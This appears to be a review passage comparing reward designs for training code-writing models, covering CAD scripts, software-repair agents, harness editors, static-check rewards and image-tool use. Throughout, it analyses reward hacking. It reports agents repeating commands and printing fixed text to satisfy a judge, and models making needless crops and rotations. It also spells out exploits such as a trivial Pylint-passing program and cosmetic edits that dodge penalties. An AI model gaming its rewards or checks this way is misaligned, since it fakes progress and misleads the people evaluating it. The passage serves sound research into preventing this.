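$R_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the script produces a solid with some volume and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{IoU}}$ measures overlap after the grader matches the size and orientation of the two solids. The code-level constraint reward $R_{\text{con}}$ is the share of a reference script's operations, positions, proportions and repeated patterns that also appear in the text of the script. The grader does not run the script to compute $R_{\text{con}}$, so a script that crashes can still earn it.

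This last property matters most when comparing a real attempt with a box. In the earlier example, suppose that the box script matches 10 percent of the reference and the real attempt matches 80 percent, whether or not it runs. Without the constraint reward, the two receive almost the same reward, 0.39 for the box and 0.40 for the real part. With it, they receive 0.42 and 0.64.

Zhai and colleagues tested combinations of the three parts on DeepCAD, a collection of mostly simple designs, starting each run from the same fine-tuned model. The last column gives the share of the reference design's geometric relations, such as two holes on the same axis, that the finished solid reproduces.

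| Reward | Invalid scripts | IoU | Relations reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 1% | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| Execution and IoU | 1% | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Execution and constraints | 1% | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| All three | 0% | 0.734 | 0.913 |

Zhai and colleagues give no measurements to support their warning about cubes. They did not train a model on execution alone, and they do not report a count of cubes. The run with execution and IoU lost a little accuracy but did not collapse. However, their measure of relations might not detect a collapse, because the model scored 0.850 on it before any training, when its IoU was only 0.160 and 98 percent of its scripts were invalid.

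The constraint reward appears to help, but the benefit depends on its weight. IoU was 0.705 at a weight of 0.1, 0.734 at 0.3, and 0.721 at 0.5. On Zero2CAD, a harder collection, the full reward raised IoU from 0.443 to 0.507 while the share of invalid scripts stayed at 23 percent. This is the opposite of falling back on simple boxes, which would make the scripts more reliable but the shapes less accurate.

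A policy could pad its script to match the reference, for instance by listing the expected calls before a line that crashes. Zhai and colleagues warn that the constraint reward, used alone, tends to produce dense scripts that do not run. A good script can also score lower under this reward if it builds the right part differently from the reference. A program could also satisfy the Triton check in *AutoTriton* or the profiler-based reward in *Dr. Kernel* without containing a useful kernel.

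### Penalizing empty work

A designer can penalize steps that could not have achieved anything, instead of penalizing failed runs. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that repair software and carry out terminal tasks.

Their reward starts with 1 for a solved task and −1 for an unsolved one. It then adds or subtracts a smaller amount for each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug or testing a fix. A language model scores part of each stage, as in *DeepPrep*'s process score, so an agent can try to earn a higher score with activity that looks diligent.

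To prevent this, the researchers wrote rules that flag individual steps. The rules cover running the same command three times in a row, repeating a command when nothing has changed since it last ran, running commands that do nothing or only wait, and running scripts that only print fixed text. They also cover steps that take no action before the task ends. No rule penalizes a command for returning an error.

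| Task and stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved, stage completed | 1.5 | −1 |
| Task solved, stage not completed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Task unsolved, stage completed | −0.8 | −1 |
| Task unsolved, stage not completed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The penalty is largest where an empty step would otherwise share the credit for a success. It adds nothing in a failed stage of a failed task. An agent cannot earn a positive reward by satisfying the rules, which apply only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least three-quarters do. Otherwise, the reward depends only on the outcome.

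Wang and colleagues removed the rules and repeated 30 steps of training on Qwen-3.5-9B. The resulting agent solved 49.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 56.0 percent for the agent trained with the rules. It repeated commands 66.8 percent more often than before training and made 18.7 percent more tool calls than the agent trained with the rules. It also printed fixed text and reread the same files to satisfy the judge, which almost never happened with the rules in place.

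This is the clearest measurement of a repaired reward among the systems here, because Wang and colleagues counted the empty actions as well as the solved tasks. But the counts include only actions that match the rules. An agent could avoid being counted by reading a different irrelevant file each time, or by creating and deleting a temporary file between repeats. Useful steps, such as waiting for a server to start, can also match the rules.

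Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turbo Harness*, penalized a more open form of inactivity, in which the model declares that no change is needed. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to decide, for each new task, whether to edit a harness, and to make the edit if so. A harness is the program around a language model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. Declining to edit is safe because the existing harness already works fairly well, while a faulty edit scores 0.

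If the editor declines and the task earns a reward of $r$, the editor gets

$$\max(0,\; r - 0.05)$$

Suppose the existing harness solves a task 60 percent of the time and an edit is valid 90 percent of the time. Without the deduction, a valid edit would need to raise the success rate above 66.7 percent to be worth trying. With the deduction, that threshold falls to 63.3 percent. The deduction's effect is small on average, but it can be large in a single update. If four edits and four refusals all lead to success, the edits each receive a reward of 1 and the refusals 0.95. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the edits an advantage of 1 and the refusals −1, the same as with a deduction of 0.5.

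An editor could avoid the deduction by adding a comment to the harness, since a cosmetic edit does not count as a refusal. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an edit also earned a bonus of 0.1 if the edited harness scored higher than the original had in an earlier run. Scores vary between runs, so a cosmetic edit would sometimes earn this bonus by chance.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the deduction or report how often the editor declined. However, they left the deduction out on both software-repair benchmarks, and on one of these the edited harnesses still raised the success rate from 50.7 to 64.0 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 doing the repairs. The editor can therefore learn useful edits without the deduction, at least on that task.

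### Replacing test results with static checks

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for rewards that do not require running the code, because tests gave their models too little to learn from. They trained two diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. On hard training problems, the test reward stayed near zero throughout.

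One alternative reward was the score from Pylint, which checks Python code for poor style and likely errors, such as undefined names. The check is static, meaning it does not run the program. The other alternatives rewarded the presence of any code (format), code that parses (syntax) and similarity to a reference solution. In the table, a problem counts as solved only if three separate attempts all pass. MBPP, like HumanEval, contains short problems, and LiveCodeBench contains harder ones.

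| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Static check | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |

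For DiffuCoder, the static-check reward outperformed the test-based reward on all three benchmarks, and each rollout took 9.4 percent less time. For Dream-Coder, the differences were small, and three cruder rewards outperformed the static check on LiveCodeBench.

The static check alone probably does not explain the large gain on HumanEval. Rewarding DiffuCoder merely for producing some code gave 65.2 percent, only about three problems fewer than the static check did. The test reward may have damaged the model, or failed to teach it something basic that the other rewards taught. Results for the models before reinforcement learning would help to settle this, but the comparison does not include them.

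A static check is also an easy target. The following program would get a nearly perfect Pylint score on any task:

```python
"""Solve the task."""
print(0)
```

A correct solution without the opening description would score lower. By the threshold formula, the trivial program should be favored even with no penalty for crashes. Ouyang and colleagues do not report such programs, and DiffuCoder's accuracy rules out a general collapse. Training started from a fine-tuned model, used a KL term, and made only one pass through the data, so the policy may not have had time to find the exploit.

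Mixing the rewards did not reliably help. Adding the format reward to the test reward lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 14.9 to 8.9 percent but raised Dream-Coder's from 3.6 to 8.7 percent. Ouyang and colleagues observed that the easy parts of the reward quickly reached their maximum while the test score barely moved, so the total rose without a matching gain in correctness. Under GRPO, a part of the reward that every program in the group earns in full cancels out of the advantages, so it can distort the update only while some programs still miss it. The rising total is therefore a poor guide to progress, but it does not by itself explain the lower accuracy.

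### When the added reward becomes the target

Rewarding the right operations can make a policy perform too many of them. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained CodeVision, a model that writes code to rotate, flip or crop a picture before answering a question about it. The training data specified which operations each picture required. In addition to the reward for its answer, the model earned a reward for using these operations correctly, with more for crops that better overlapped the relevant region.

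The design already rewarded a second crop only for its improvement over the best crop so far, so repeating the same crop earned nothing. The researchers still saw the policy exploit the extra reward during training. For example, it cropped again for a slightly better overlap after finding the answer, and it rotated a picture that was already upright. It could also try all three rotations in turn to be sure of including the correct one.

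Guo and colleagues responded by subtracting a cost from the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta_1 \sum_t R_{\text{strategy}}(a_t) - \beta_2 P_{\text{cost}}$$

The sum is the total reward for the operations, and $P_{\text{cost}}$ penalizes waste. One of its three components penalizes every tool call beyond the number required plus one. If a picture needs one rotation, the model can make two calls without this penalty, so it could still guess two of the three rotations and be right two times in three. A separate bonus for using exactly the required operations encourages it to choose correctly the first time.

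The reward also includes a bonus for any attempt that uses at least one optional operation and gets the answer right. Hong and colleagues' model wrote code blocks containing only comments under Zheng and colleagues' bonus, which had the same form. In CodeVision, the model could earn the bonus by adjusting the contrast on a question it can answer without doing so. The limit on calls would not prevent this, because it always allows one extra call without a penalty.

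### Whether a better reward replaces warm-up

Fixing the reward changes which programs training reinforces, but training can reinforce only programs that the policy sometimes writes. Most of the systems above began with supervised training, so their results do not isolate the effect of the reward.

| Study | Supervised training first | Trivial or wasteful behaviour reported during training |
|---|---|---|
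| Yan and colleagues | about 73,000 diagrams | nearly empty files under the summed reward |
| Zhai and colleagues | one pass through the full dataset | none measured |
| Guo and colleagues | about 5,000 examples | needless crops and rotations |
| Ouyang and colleagues | started from fine-tuned models | none reported |
| Wang and colleagues | no separate stage reported | empty and repeated commands without the rules |
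| Zhang and colleagues | no separate stage reported | none reported |

The first and third rows show that a policy still needs a good reward after warm-up. Yan and colleagues' policy had trained on tens of thousands of complete diagrams and still drifted to nearly empty ones when the reward favoured them. *AutoTriton* similarly returned to plain PyTorch after its Triton check was removed.

The evidence that a good reward makes warm-up unnecessary comes from models that were already capable. Wang and colleagues' agent solved 44.0 percent of its benchmark tasks before training. Zhang and colleagues gave their editor a written list of edits that had worked or failed in an earlier search. This list supplied knowledge that a warm-up might otherwise have provided. On one benchmark, the full method reached 64.0 percent, reinforcement learning without the list reached 49.3 percent, and the list without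 reinforcement learning reached 50.0 percent.

*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to relying on the reward. It applies GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, which has to write programs that choose the best combination of items under strict rules. The shortcut is to rank the items by individual value and take the top ones, ignoring how they affect one another. The reward penalizes this shortcut and gives no credit for solution quality if the chosen items break any rule. It also gives smaller credits for valid code and the right format.

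After 90 training steps, the programs obeyed all the rules on 97.8 percent of test problems, and their solutions scored on average 5.0 percent below the best known. The best of 64 programs from the untrained model obeyed the rules on 85.6 percent of problems and scored 28.7 percent below the best known. The trained model's programs varied little, and nearly all the successful ones used simulated annealing, an ambitious search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. The untrained model often chose this method too, but got the rule for accepting worse solutions wrong.

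Massoudi and colleagues also found that a softer version of the rule check failed and that early trials with a 7-billion-parameter model were too unstable. Their success therefore depended on a capable starting model as well as on the reward.

Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that helping a model find good programs can sometimes make a new reward unnecessary. In one experiment, they kept the test reward but showed DiffuCoder the first half of the correct solution during training. Evaluated without hints, it scored 68.9, 61.7 and 15.0 percent on the three benchmarks, about the same as when it was trained with the static check and no hints. The test reward was adequate once the model produced enough passing programs.

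*ConCAD* would be a good test of the opposite substitution. With 98 percent of scripts invalid before SFT, about 92 percent of groups of four would contain no valid part, and the model would rarely learn anything from a reward based only on the finished shape. The constraint reward could still rank those failed scripts by how closely they followed the reference. Zhai and colleagues started every run from the fine-tuned model, so they did not test whether that would be enough.
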